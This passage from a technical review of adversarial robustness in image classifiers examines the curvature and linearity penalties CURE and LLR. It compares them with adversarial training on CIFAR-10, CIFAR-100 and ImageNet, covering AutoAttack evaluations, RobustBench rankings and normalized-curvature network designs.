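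The measure also detects creases. For the earlier crease at distance 0.1, the error at distance 1 is 4.5. CURE's finite step would detect that crease too, but it would miss a loss that is flat at both ends of the step and steep in between. If the slope is 5 between distances 0.4 and 0.6 and 0 everywhere else, the gradients at distances 0 and 1 are equal, so CURE's penalty is zero even though the loss has risen by 1. The error at distance 1 is also 1, so γ is at least 1.

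Qin and colleagues estimated the maximum with 50 gradient steps, so their values of γ are lower bounds. They first measured γ on wide residual networks that they had trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps per update. With one or two steps, γ on the training pictures was around 10, whereas the loss itself is only 2.3 when a network guesses evenly among ten classes. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1. Robust accuracy was 0.0% with one or two steps, and rose only from 45.9% with four steps to 46.1% with sixteen. γ thus separates failed adversarial training from successful training. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) track a related measure of nonlinearity to predict when single-step training is about to fail.

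### From linearity to a bound on the loss

Proposition 4.1 of Qin and colleagues connects γ to the loss under attack. For every perturbation δ within the radius,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ(ε, x)

The proof starts from the definition of the error, L(x + δ) − L(x) = g·δ + e(δ). The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and |e(δ)| is at most γ because γ is the largest error in the neighbourhood. Therefore |L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ.

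Unlike the theorem behind CURE, this statement is about the true loss, not a quadratic approximation of it. In principle it can certify that a picture's label won't change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, |g·δ| is at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the clean loss is 0.1, this upper limit is 0.2 and γ is 0.3, then no allowed perturbation can raise the loss above 0.6. The label cannot change because the loss stays below the threshold of 0.69. In practice a search for γ may miss the worst error, which would make the certificate invalid.

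The bound has two terms, so a small γ, like a small curvature, does not suffice if the slope is steep.

### The penalty and its inner search

The local linearity regularizer (LLR) penalises both terms. Let δ_LLR be the perturbation at which the linear prediction fails most. The network trains on

L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |g·δ_LLR|

where λ and μ are weights. For each batch of training pictures, the algorithm runs as follows:

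1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ within the radius for each picture.
2. Compute how |e(δ)| changes with δ, move δ in the direction that increases it, and bring δ back within the radius if it has left. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
3. Insert the final δ into the objective and update the network's weights to lower the result.

Qin and colleagues increased the radius gradually from zero, over 15 epochs on CIFAR-10. They also replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which has the same overall shape but no kink, to make the loss smooth. The networks they retrained for comparison also used softplus, so the activation doesn't give LLR an advantage over those networks.

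LLR's inner search is PGD, but it looks for the δ with the largest prediction error, whereas adversarial training looks for the δ with the highest loss. In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews of the paper, one reviewer pointed out this similarity and, with reason, found the logic of the gradient term unclear. The proposition bounds the loss at *every* δ, so one would expect a penalty on the whole gradient, but LLR penalises the slope only in the direction of δ_LLR. Suppose that the gradient is 3 for each of two inputs, and that the loss bends most when one input rises and the other falls. Then δ_LLR is (ε, −ε) and the gradient term is 3ε − 3ε = 0, but an attacker who raises both inputs by ε still gains 6ε from the slope. The objective therefore controls the loss less directly elsewhere in the neighbourhood than at the point that the search finds.

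### What each term contributes

To separate the effects of the two terms, Qin and colleagues trained networks with γ alone and with the full penalty on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures, then robust accuracy.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | ImageNet, radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| γ alone | 84.75% / 49.38% | 71.40% / 41.30% |
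| γ and the gradient term | 86.83% / 51.13% | 72.70% / 47.00% |

The robust accuracies in the two columns come from different attacks. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues used a multi-targeted attack, which tries every wrong class and counts a success if any of them works. On ImageNet, this would have meant looping over 1,000 classes, so they used an untargeted attack, which pushes the image towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. Both attacks took 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

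Penalising nonlinearity alone produces most of the robustness on both datasets. Adding the gradient term raises robust accuracy by another 1.75 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.70 on ImageNet, and it also slightly raises accuracy on unperturbed images.

The comparison lacks a third network trained with the gradient term alone, so we can't tell how much γ adds to a penalty on slope. Even with that network, the effects of the two terms would overlap. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports the average error of linear interpolation on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. Compared with ordinary training, a penalty on the size of the gradient alone cut that error about 190-fold, and adversarial training cut it about 430-fold. A penalty on slope can therefore make the loss more linear, and with cross-entropy a small γ also limits the slope.

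### Two steps of search

The clearest evidence that linearity has its own effect on robustness comes from an experiment by Qin and colleagues. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 either adversarially or with γ alone, limiting the search to one or two inner steps in each case. The robust accuracies below are under the multi-targeted attack.

| Training | Inner steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
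|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| γ alone | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| γ alone | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |

With two steps, changing the quantity that the search maximises and the training lowers took the network from no robustness to 44.50%. The geometry also changed. On test pictures, two-step LLR gave values of γ similar to those from 20-step adversarial training, while two-step adversarial training gave much larger ones. Perturbations that fooled the two-step adversarially trained network looked like random noise, which Qin and colleagues take as a sign of gradient masking.

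One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked why minimising an upper bound on the rise in loss should work better than minimising the rise itself, as adversarial training does. A small example suggests an answer. Suppose that the loss at a picture x is 0.1 and that the gradient there predicts a rise of 3 along the δ found by a short search, but the loss surface bends so that the actual loss at x + δ is also 0.1. Adversarial training then has almost no loss left to reduce there, although a longer search might find a perturbation with a high loss. The linear prediction is wrong by 3, so γ is at least 3 and LLR penalises the bend heavily. A single search step still wasn't enough to make this work, as in the 1.60% result, so LLR also depends on how well it searches.

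Two-step adversarial training can work, however. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports 48.43% robust accuracy with it on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, averaged over five runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the most likely reasons for the difference are their learning-rate schedule, which can act like early stopping, their use of plain sign steps where Qin and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, and their choice of step size. They moved each input by 4/255, about 0.016, per step, while Qin and colleagues list an Adam step size of 0.1 for their CIFAR-10 training. Adam's first step moves each input by roughly the full step size, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the two-step runs used the same setting, that step was wider than the entire permitted range of 0.063 and would have pushed every input to the edge of the range.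 Such a crude search could easily ruin adversarial training. If it did, LLR's success with the same search would show that LLR works even with a poor search, which is useful but narrower than what the table suggests.

The 48.43% and the 44.50% are not directly comparable either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a smaller network, which should have lowered their robust accuracy. They attacked it using 50-step PGD with ten restarts, and they estimate that the difference between the attacks accounts for only about one point. But their network's clean accuracy was 82.15%, about eight points lower than two-step LLR's, and training methods can usually trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Their two-step method was also unreliable at radius 16/255, where its robust accuracy averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points between runs.

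### ImageNet in 2019

The small number of steps matters most on ImageNet, where adversarial training required an enormous amount of computation. Qin and colleagues trained a 152-layer residual network with two-step LLR at radius 4/255. They compared it with two networks trained with 30 attack steps per update, one using standard adversarial training and the other adding denoising layers, which smooth the network's internal features. At radius 16/255, LLR used ten steps, and the comparison networks were ones other researchers had published. The last column gives the success rate of an attack that tries to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong class, so lower is better there.

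| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, untargeted | Random-target success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial | 69.20% | 39.70% | 0.50% |
| 4/255 | Adversarial, denoising | 69.70% | 38.90% | 0.40% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 72.70% | 47.00% | 0.40% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial | 64.10% | 6.30% | 40.00% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial, denoising | 66.80% | 7.50% | 38.00% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 51.20% | 6.10% | 43.80% |

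At the smaller radius, LLR beat adversarial training by 7.3 points under attack and by 3.5 points on clean pictures. Qin and colleagues tested on only 1,000 pictures, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but a gap of 7.3 points is too large to be sampling error. The network trained with γ alone reached 41.30%, only 1.6 points above adversarial training, and sampling error could explain that gap. On ImageNet, then, the linearity term by itself roughly matched adversarial training, and only adding the gradient term produced a clear lead.

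Training for 110 epochs on 128 Google TPUv3 cores took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training. LLR used one-fifteenth as many search steps but was only about five times faster, in part because its weight updates require differentiating through the input gradient.

At 16/255, LLR was no longer more robust than the published networks, and its clean accuracy was 13 to 16 points lower. Qin and colleagues argue that this radius is too large for a fair test because the perturbations become plainly visible. In one picture of a bobsled, the attack erased the curb beside the track and drew faint objects on the white background. Their training schedule may also have hurt LLR's results. They report increasing the radius over 90 epochs but training for only 55. If both numbers are right, the network never trained at the full radius.

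These were leading results for 2019, but *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reported a network that beat the previous ImageNet best by 9.5 points in clean accuracy and 11.6 points in robustness. That network was larger and of a different kind, and it was trained adversarially, with smooth activations in place of ReLU.

### How much of LLR is adversarial training?

LLR is a less clean intervention than a penalty on curvature at the picture, because it also trains the network, in effect, on labelled perturbed pictures. The trainer has to evaluate the loss at x + δ_LLR using the picture's true label. On CIFAR-10, apart from the two-step experiment, the search for δ_LLR took 10 steps for the smaller network and 15 for the larger one. Adversarial training commonly uses as many steps, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion say the two methods need about the same amount of computation.

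The objective itself shows how close the methods are. Set λ and μ to one and call the point that the search finds δ. By the argument behind Proposition 4.1,

L(x) + |e(δ)| + |g·δ| ≥ L(x + δ)

The left side is the LLR objective, and the right side is what adversarial training would minimise at the same point. If the slope raises the loss along δ and the loss also bends upwards, both terms are positive and the two sides are equal. LLR is then adversarial training on a perturbation chosen for the error in the linear prediction of the loss.

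The weights that Qin and colleagues used were at least this large. Relative to the weight on the clean loss, λ was 2 and μ was 1.5 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at 4/255, λ was 1 and μ was 2. When both terms are positive, the ImageNet objective therefore equals

L(x + δ) + g·δ

which is the adversarial loss at δ plus an extra penalty on the slope. In that case nonlinearity carries no more weight than adversarial training would already give it. The methods differ when the loss bends downwards, as it does in a network that masks its gradients. There the adversarial loss is small, but LLR's penalty is large.

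Dropping the gradient term gives a cleaner test, but it doesn't remove the overlap. In the linear two-class example, moving from the picture to the boundary raises the loss by 0.686, and 0.653 of that (95%) is error in the linear prediction of the loss, even though the score is exactly linear. The classifier is confident at the picture, so the loss has hardly any slope there and almost any rise counts as a departure from linearity. So for pictures that a network labels confidently, lowering γ is nearly the same as lowering the loss under attack. The 49.38% that Qin and colleagues obtained with γ alone on CIFAR-10 can't be credited to linearity separately from a low adversarial loss.

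Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried enforcing local linearity without searching for worst-case points. Their penalty, ELLE (efficient local linearity enforcement), draws two random points within the radius and a third on the line between them, then compares the loss at the third point with the value interpolated from the other two. They normally add ELLE to FGSM training, but in one experiment on SVHN they removed the attack and kept only the penalty. At radius 12/255, the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 5.07%, compared with 32.17% with the attack left in and 0% for ordinary training. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is wide, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that training needs information about the adversarial direction. A likely reason is that most random directions miss the few in which the loss bends strongly, which is also why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues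 gave up random directions in CURE.

Penalizing nonlinearity in random directions does help when training also includes an attack, which supplies the adversarial direction. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested several linearity penalties for single-step training on CIFAR-10, including a form of LLR that saves compute by using a random δ instead of searching for one. At radius 8/255, training with this penalty gave 42.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0% for FGSM training without a penalty and 46.95% for adversarial training with ten-step PGD.

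## How closely do these penalties match adversarial training under stronger attacks?

Robust accuracy counts an image as safe whenever the chosen attack fails on it, so a weak attack can overstate robustness. This matters more for CURE and LLR than for most defences, because most attacks follow the gradient of the loss and these penalties train the network to change how that gradient behaves. If the loss becomes nearly linear, even a weak attack often measures robustness accurately, as Qin and colleagues point out. But the change can also hinder the attack without making the network safer, for example if the network becomes so confident that its gradient vanishes. The penalty is low in both cases, and a single gradient-based attack may not distinguish them.

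### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a network gives the true class a score of 10 and the next two classes 6 and 2. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but it reduces the total probability assigned to the wrong classes from about 0.018 to about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is small enough to cause the masking by saturation described in the first section.

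AutoAttack combines four attacks, and a picture counts as correctly classified only if all of them fail:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it restarts from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number. It attacks nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
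- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It uses the gradients of the scores, which can remain useful when the gradient of the loss has vanished.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the picture and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 evaluations of the network.

In its basic form, the loss that gives APGD-DLR its name is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

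where z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example above it equals −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, both before and after the multiplication. The version that targets particular classes replaces the highest wrong score with the target's score and slightly alters the denominator.

Two defences show why it matters to test with a mixture of attacks. A network by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE because nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, but APGD-DLR reduced its accuracy to 41.16%. A network by Xiao and colleagues has scores that jump abruptly as the picture changes. FAB didn't fool it on any picture, but Square Attack cut its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

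### CURE and LLR under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for five of them on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. WRN-28-10, for example, is a wide residual network with depth 28 and widening factor 10. The last two rows show the network released by Mądry and colleagues and a later one that Rice and colleagues trained with early stopping.

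| Network | Reported | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, WRN-28-10 | 41.4 | 41.72 | 38.50 | 38.97 | 47.69 | 38.50 |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3 | 36.65 | 33.70 | 34.08 | 43.46 | 33.70 |
| LLR, WRN-40-8 | 52.81 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |
| Adversarial, WRN-34-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial, stopped early, WRN-34-20 | 58 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.83 | 61.37 | 53.42 |

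The robustness of CURE and LLR is real. CURE lost 2.9 points on the larger network and 2.6 on the smaller one, about as much as the original adversarially trained network, which lost 3.0. Nine of the 25 networks that Croce and Hein tested in this setting lost more than ten points, and some fell to nearly zero. Square Attack was also the weakest of the four attacks on every network in the table. This is evidence against masked gradients, as is the earlier SPSA test of CURE.

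AutoAttack lowered accuracy below the reported figure for all of the 49 models except LLR. LLR was the exception because Qin and colleagues had already attacked it very thoroughly, using 36,000 gradient steps per image, compared with about 1,900 for the three gradient-based parts of AutoAttack.

The CURE networks lost further accuracy when the attack maximised a different loss. APGD-CE, which searches harder on the same cross-entropy loss, did no better against them than the original 20-step PGD. On the larger network, the untargeted form of the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 40.29%, and attacking each wrong class in turn reduced it to 38.50%. This fits the penalty's aim of making the cross-entropy loss easy to search.

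When there are more than two classes, an attack can maximize the cross-entropy loss and still miss a perturbation that changes the label, even if the loss is easy to search. Suppose one perturbation lowers the true class's probability to 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong classes, while another lowers it to 0.45 and gives 0.55 to one wrong class. The loss is 0.92 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, so an attack that maximizes it would select the first perturbation, although only the second changes the label. Making the loss more linear doesn't remove this problem. Nor is the problem specific to smoothness penalties, since the early-stopped network's accuracy was 3.6 points lower under APGD-DLR than under APGD-CE.

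Under AutoAttack, CURE's larger network scores 5.5 points lower than the original adversarially trained network and 15 points lower than the early-stopped one. LLR scores 8.8 points higher than the original and slightly lower than the early-stopped one. But these five networks differ in size, activation and training schedule as well as method, and the early-stopped network's layers are two and a half times as wide as LLR's.

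### The same network trained four ways

Qin and colleagues removed most of those differences by training their own networks with CURE, adversarial training, TRADES and LLR, all with the same architecture and softplus activations. TRADES, a 2019 method, trains on clean pictures and adds a penalty on how much an attack within the radius can change the network's predicted probabilities. The table gives accuracy on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures for WRN-28-8. The attacks grow stronger from left to right, ending with the Multi-Targeted attack described in the previous section.

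| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Untargeted | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Under the strongest attack, CURE is 3.4 points less accurate than adversarial training, and LLR is 2.3 points more accurate. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point, so neither gap is likely to come from the choice of images. Each row is a single training run, but the order was the same on the deeper WRN-40-8, with 45.51% for CURE, 49.79% for adversarial training, 50.53% for TRADES and 52.81% for LLR.

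The ranking depends on the strength of the attack. Under the 20-step attack, adversarial training comes first and CURE trails it by 8.2 points. Under the stronger attacks, adversarial training drops eight points and each of the two penalties drops about three. A researcher who used only the weaker 20-step attack would have concluded that LLR was worse than adversarial training and CURE much worse.

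Qin and colleagues suggest that LLR loses less accuracy under stronger attacks because it makes the loss more linear, and that ordinary adversarial training may involve some gradient masking. The published networks don't show the same difference. When Croce and Hein switched from the untargeted to the targeted DLR loss, accuracy fell by 2.61 points for LLR, 2.29 for the early-stopped network and 1.75 for the original adversarially trained network. The large drop in the table may therefore reflect how Qin and colleagues trained their adversarial baseline rather than a general weakness of adversarial training.

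The training recipe matters as much as the method. The published CURE network had 37.57% accuracy under the Multi-Targeted attack, and retraining with softplus and a new learning-rate schedule raised it by 7.9 points, more than the 5.7 points between CURE and LLR in the table. The retrained CURE network also beats the published adversarially trained one, which had 44.54%. Qin and colleagues credit the schedule for most of the improvement in their retrained networks. Replacing ReLU with softplus in WRN-40-8 raised accuracy from 46.89% to 49.79% for adversarial training but lowered it from 50.84% to 50.53% for TRADES.

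The evidence suggests that CURE achieves most of the robustness of adversarial training and that LLR roughly matches it. LLR leads by two or three points, but a new training recipe can change scores by more than that. Adversarial training with early stopping later scored slightly higher than LLR, though with a much wider network.

### The benchmark in 2026

Adversarial training has improved a great deal in the several years since these results. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for them, LLR is 69th for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the network by Mądry and colleagues is 79th, and CURE is 87th. (RobustBench lists the CURE network as a ResNet-18, but its accuracies are those of the WRN-28-10.) Two other regularizers do far worse. Manifold regularization, which encourages stable outputs near the data, has 1.35% robust accuracy,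 and a method that trains input gradients to resemble images has 0.26%.

The leading network, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. It is a very large WRN-94-16, trained adversarially on the data set's 50,000 training images plus 300 million synthetic ones. The highest achievable accuracy under attack may be well below 100%. From a small human evaluation, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people's accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%, because some perturbations change an image so much that it no longer matches its label.

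The second-place entry takes the same network and adds MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations in the network's internal features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the new operation. AutoAttack can therefore still overestimate robustness when a defence adds a component that interferes with gradients, but it seems accurate for more conventional networks. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used an algorithm to assemble a new set of attacks. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks they tested, accuracy under these attacks was at most 0.09 points lower than under AutoAttack.

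*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top RobustBench entry for ImageNet at radius 4/255 has 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, and that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The top entry adds MeanSparse to an adversarially trained Swin-L, a large vision transformer. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses a Swin-L that was adversarially trained with only three PGD steps per update. Outside the leaderboard, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% for a billion-parameter network adversarially trained on a billion images.

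The 21-point gap between LLR and the CIFAR-10 leader doesn't measure the difference between a linearity penalty and adversarial training. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* observes that the best networks are often very large ones that industrial laboratories train adversarially with big computing budgets. Extra data also has a large effect. On RobustBench, a 2024 variant of TRADES scores 57.09% with a WRN-34-10 trained without extra images and 67.73% with a smaller WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images. CURE and LLR each have only one entry, trained without extra data, so we can't tell from the leaderboard how much they would have gained from it.

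Linearity penalties are still used alongside adversarial training. Teymourian and colleagues, for example, include ELLE among their methods for single-step training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* gives a more modern test of a related penalty, on the size of the input gradient. A model trained with this penalty and no adversarial examples reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet.

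## Is low curvature enough if the gradient stays large?

CURE and LLR make networks robust, but they reduce both the curvature of the loss and the size of its gradient, so their results don't show which reduction causes the robustness. A better test would lower the curvature and leave the gradient's size unchanged. This is hard to do with a penalty on the loss because the gradient and curvature of cross-entropy are linked.

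### Where loss curvature comes from

Let z be the vector of class scores, p the vector of probabilities that the network computes from them, and y a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Let J be the Jacobian of the scores, a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the class scores with respect to the picture. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss once and then again gives

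g = Jᵀ(p − y)

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²zₖ

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. With two classes, this reduces to the formula used earlier to analyse CURE. As there, one part depends on how steep the scores are, and the other (here the sum on the right) contains the scores' own curvature.

In a ReLU network that sum vanishes at almost every point. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived an exact formula for the remaining term and proved that the term has no negative eigenvalues. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) adds that its rank is at most the number of classes. So at almost any CIFAR-10 image, the loss of a ReLU network curves in at most ten of 3,072 independent directions, and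 only upwards. (The curvature profiles that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured include negative values, presumably because their finite steps crossed creases between the network's linear regions.) Training can lower the exact Hessian of such a network only by making the scores less steep or the probabilities more extreme.

For confident predictions the tie is tighter still. Singla and colleagues proved that when the predicted class has a probability near one and there are many classes, H has approximately one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is nearly parallel to the gradient. If the network is right and spreads the remaining probability evenly, that eigenvalue is about

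ν ≈ ‖g‖² · p / (1 − p)

where p is now the probability of the true class alone. For a linear score with two classes the relation is exact. At a fixed confidence, halving the gradient therefore cuts the curvature to a quarter.

### Why penalising nonlinearity also lowers the slope

Qin and colleagues proved a similar result for γ, the largest error of the linear prediction within the radius. With cross-entropy, every perturbation δ within the radius satisfies

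|g·δ| ≤ √( (2/p) · (γ(ε, x) + |q(δ)|) )

Here q(δ) is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss that uses only the part of the Hessian built from J. The proof has three steps:

1. Call that part G. The linear prediction misses the true loss by at most γ, and the quadratic approximation misses it by q(δ), so ½δᵀGδ can be at most γ + |q(δ)|.
2. The same probabilities and the same Jacobian appear in both g and G. Factoring diag(p) − ppᵀ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (g·δ)² ≤ δᵀGδ / p.
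3. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.9, γ is 0.1 and q(δ) is negligible. The slope can raise the loss by at most 0.47. If training cuts γ to 0.01, this limit falls to 0.15. Because the limit depends on the square root of γ, a tenfold cut in γ lowers it only about threefold. This may be one reason why LLR's separate gradient term still helped, especially on ImageNet. The bound is also weak when the network gets an image badly wrong, because p is small, or when the scores bend so much that q(δ) is large.

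Qin and colleagues note that no such bound exists for loss functions in general, and a steep linear loss is a counterexample. Cross-entropy can't be both steep and linear around an image that the network labels correctly, because the loss flattens as the probability of the true class approaches one.

### A flatter loss with the same boundary

Shrinking the weights of a linear classifier can flatten the loss without moving the boundary. Suppose a two-class linear classifier has a weight vector w of length 10 and gives the true class a probability p of 0.9 on some picture. The score is then log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and the distance to the boundary is 2.20/10 = 0.22. The curvature of the loss is p(1 − p)‖w‖² = 0.09 × 100 = 9.

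Halving all the weights lowers the score to 1.10 and the probability to 0.75. The curvature becomes 0.1875 × 25, or about 4.7, but the distance to the boundary is 1.10/5, which is still 0.22.

The loss at the picture is now nearly half as curved, but an attacker needs exactly the same perturbation as before. The gradient grows from 1 to 1.25, and the gap between the loss at the picture and the threshold for an error shrinks from 0.59 to 0.41. Together, these changes offset the lower curvature. An experimenter who reported only curvature would record a large improvement, even though the classifier makes the same decision on every input as before.

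### Measuring curvature relative to slope

Srinivas and colleagues wanted to know whether robust networks are really more linear or only less steep. Robust networks have small gradients, and small gradients tend to come with small Hessians, so the Hessian alone can't answer this. They therefore divided one by the other. The *normalized curvature* at a picture is

C(x) = ‖H‖ / (‖g‖ + ε₀)

where ‖H‖ is the size of the largest eigenvalue and ε₀ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves C essentially unchanged. A steep plane and a gentle plane both have a normalized curvature of zero.

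C measures how quickly the gradient changes in proportion to its own length. Over a short distance r, the gradient changes by up to about r·C times its length, so a network with C = 100 can have an entirely different gradient only 0.01 away. Srinivas and colleagues also bounded how much the loss can change over the same distance. In its approximate form, which treats the loss as quadratic, the bound is

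|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≲ r‖g‖ · (1 + ½ r·C(x)), where r = ‖δ‖

The gradient multiplies the whole expression, so reducing C helps only until the bracket reaches one. After that, only a smaller gradient lowers the bound. Srinivas and colleagues describe low curvature as necessary for robustness, but an upper bound shows only that a small gradient and low curvature together are sufficient to keep the loss from changing much.

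Normalized curvature doesn't change when the loss is rescaled, but it does change when the scores are rescaled. For the linear score it equals p‖w‖, so halving the weights in the example lowers it from 9 to 3.75, a larger drop than in the raw curvature, even though the boundary doesn't move.

### Building a network with low curvature

To lower normalized curvature without acting on the gradient, Srinivas and colleagues changed the network's parts instead of adding a term that depends on the pictures. Suppose that a picture were a single number and passed through a function u and then a function v. The chain rule gives

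|(v∘u)″ / (v∘u)′| ≤ |u″/u′| + |v″/v′| · |u′|

The normalized curvature of the composed function is at most u's curvature plus v's curvature multiplied by how much u stretches its input. A similar bound holds for deep networks. Linear layers have no curvature of their own, so controlling a network's curvature means controlling how sharply its activations bend and how much its layers stretch their inputs.

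- *Centered softplus* replaces ReLU. It is the function (1/β) · log((1 + e^(βx))/2), and its normalized curvature never exceeds β. With a large β it behaves like ReLU, and as β approaches zero it approaches the straight line x/2. Ordinary softplus would grow without limit as β shrinks, which is why the centered version subtracts the value at zero.
- *Spectral normalisation* divides each layer's weights by the layer's largest singular value, the most that it can stretch any input. Afterwards the layer can't increase the distance between two inputs.
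- *Bounded batch normalisation* limits the layers that rescale features by their standard deviation. Forcing their maximum stretch down to one made training fail or diverge, so each layer learns its own limit.

Training then penalises the β of every activation and the logarithm of every batch-normalisation limit. The penalty needs no input gradients, and an epoch took about 160 seconds, roughly a third as long as with CURE. Used alone, either centered softplus or bounded batch normalisation lowered the normalized curvature about as much as all three parts together, while spectral normalisation alone did not lower it.

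### What happened when only the curvature fell

The earlier CIFAR-100 comparison of CURE with adversarial training also included this low-curvature network and a second network that uses softplus with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. Srinivas and colleagues tested a penalty on the size of the input gradient too, both alone and combined with the low-curvature design. All figures are for test images, and robust accuracy is measured under PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1.

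| Training | Gradient size | Loss curvature | Normalized curvature | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 37.6% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 38.0% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 61.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 61.3% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 63.4% |
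| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 64.7% |

The low-curvature design cut normalized curvature by about three-quarters, almost to the level of adversarial training, but it did not shrink the gradient. Robust accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, compared with 27.2 for adversarial training. The softplus network shows the same pattern, with a gain of half a point. Clean accuracy, measured on unaltered pictures, was between 76% and 78% for every network, so the robust networks gave up little of it.

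The most informative comparison is between CURE and the low-curvature network. CURE's network had higher normalized curvature and only slightly lower loss curvature, yet its robust accuracy was 21.6 points higher. The large difference between them in the table is in gradient size. Although CURE was designed to reduce curvature, it produced about the same gradient size and robust accuracy as the gradient penalty. CURE's success on CIFAR-100 is therefore hard to attribute to low curvature alone.

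Curvature did make some difference once the gradient was small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points at radius 0.1 and by 4.6 points at radius 0.2, although the gradient became slightly larger. A larger benefit at the larger radius is expected, because the effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance, while the effect of slope grows only in proportion to it.

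The approximate bound on the loss may explain why reducing curvature alone achieved so little. With the averages in the table, it limits the rise in loss at radius 0.1 to about 29 for the ordinary network and 10 for the low-curvature one. Both are far too high to guarantee protection for a typical picture, since guessing evenly among 100 classes gives a loss of only 4.6. The limit is about 4.9 with the gradient penalty and 2.2 with both methods. The calculation is rough because averages don't show the large differences between pictures, and it wrongly ranks the network trained with both methods above the adversarially trained one.

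### How far the experiment goes

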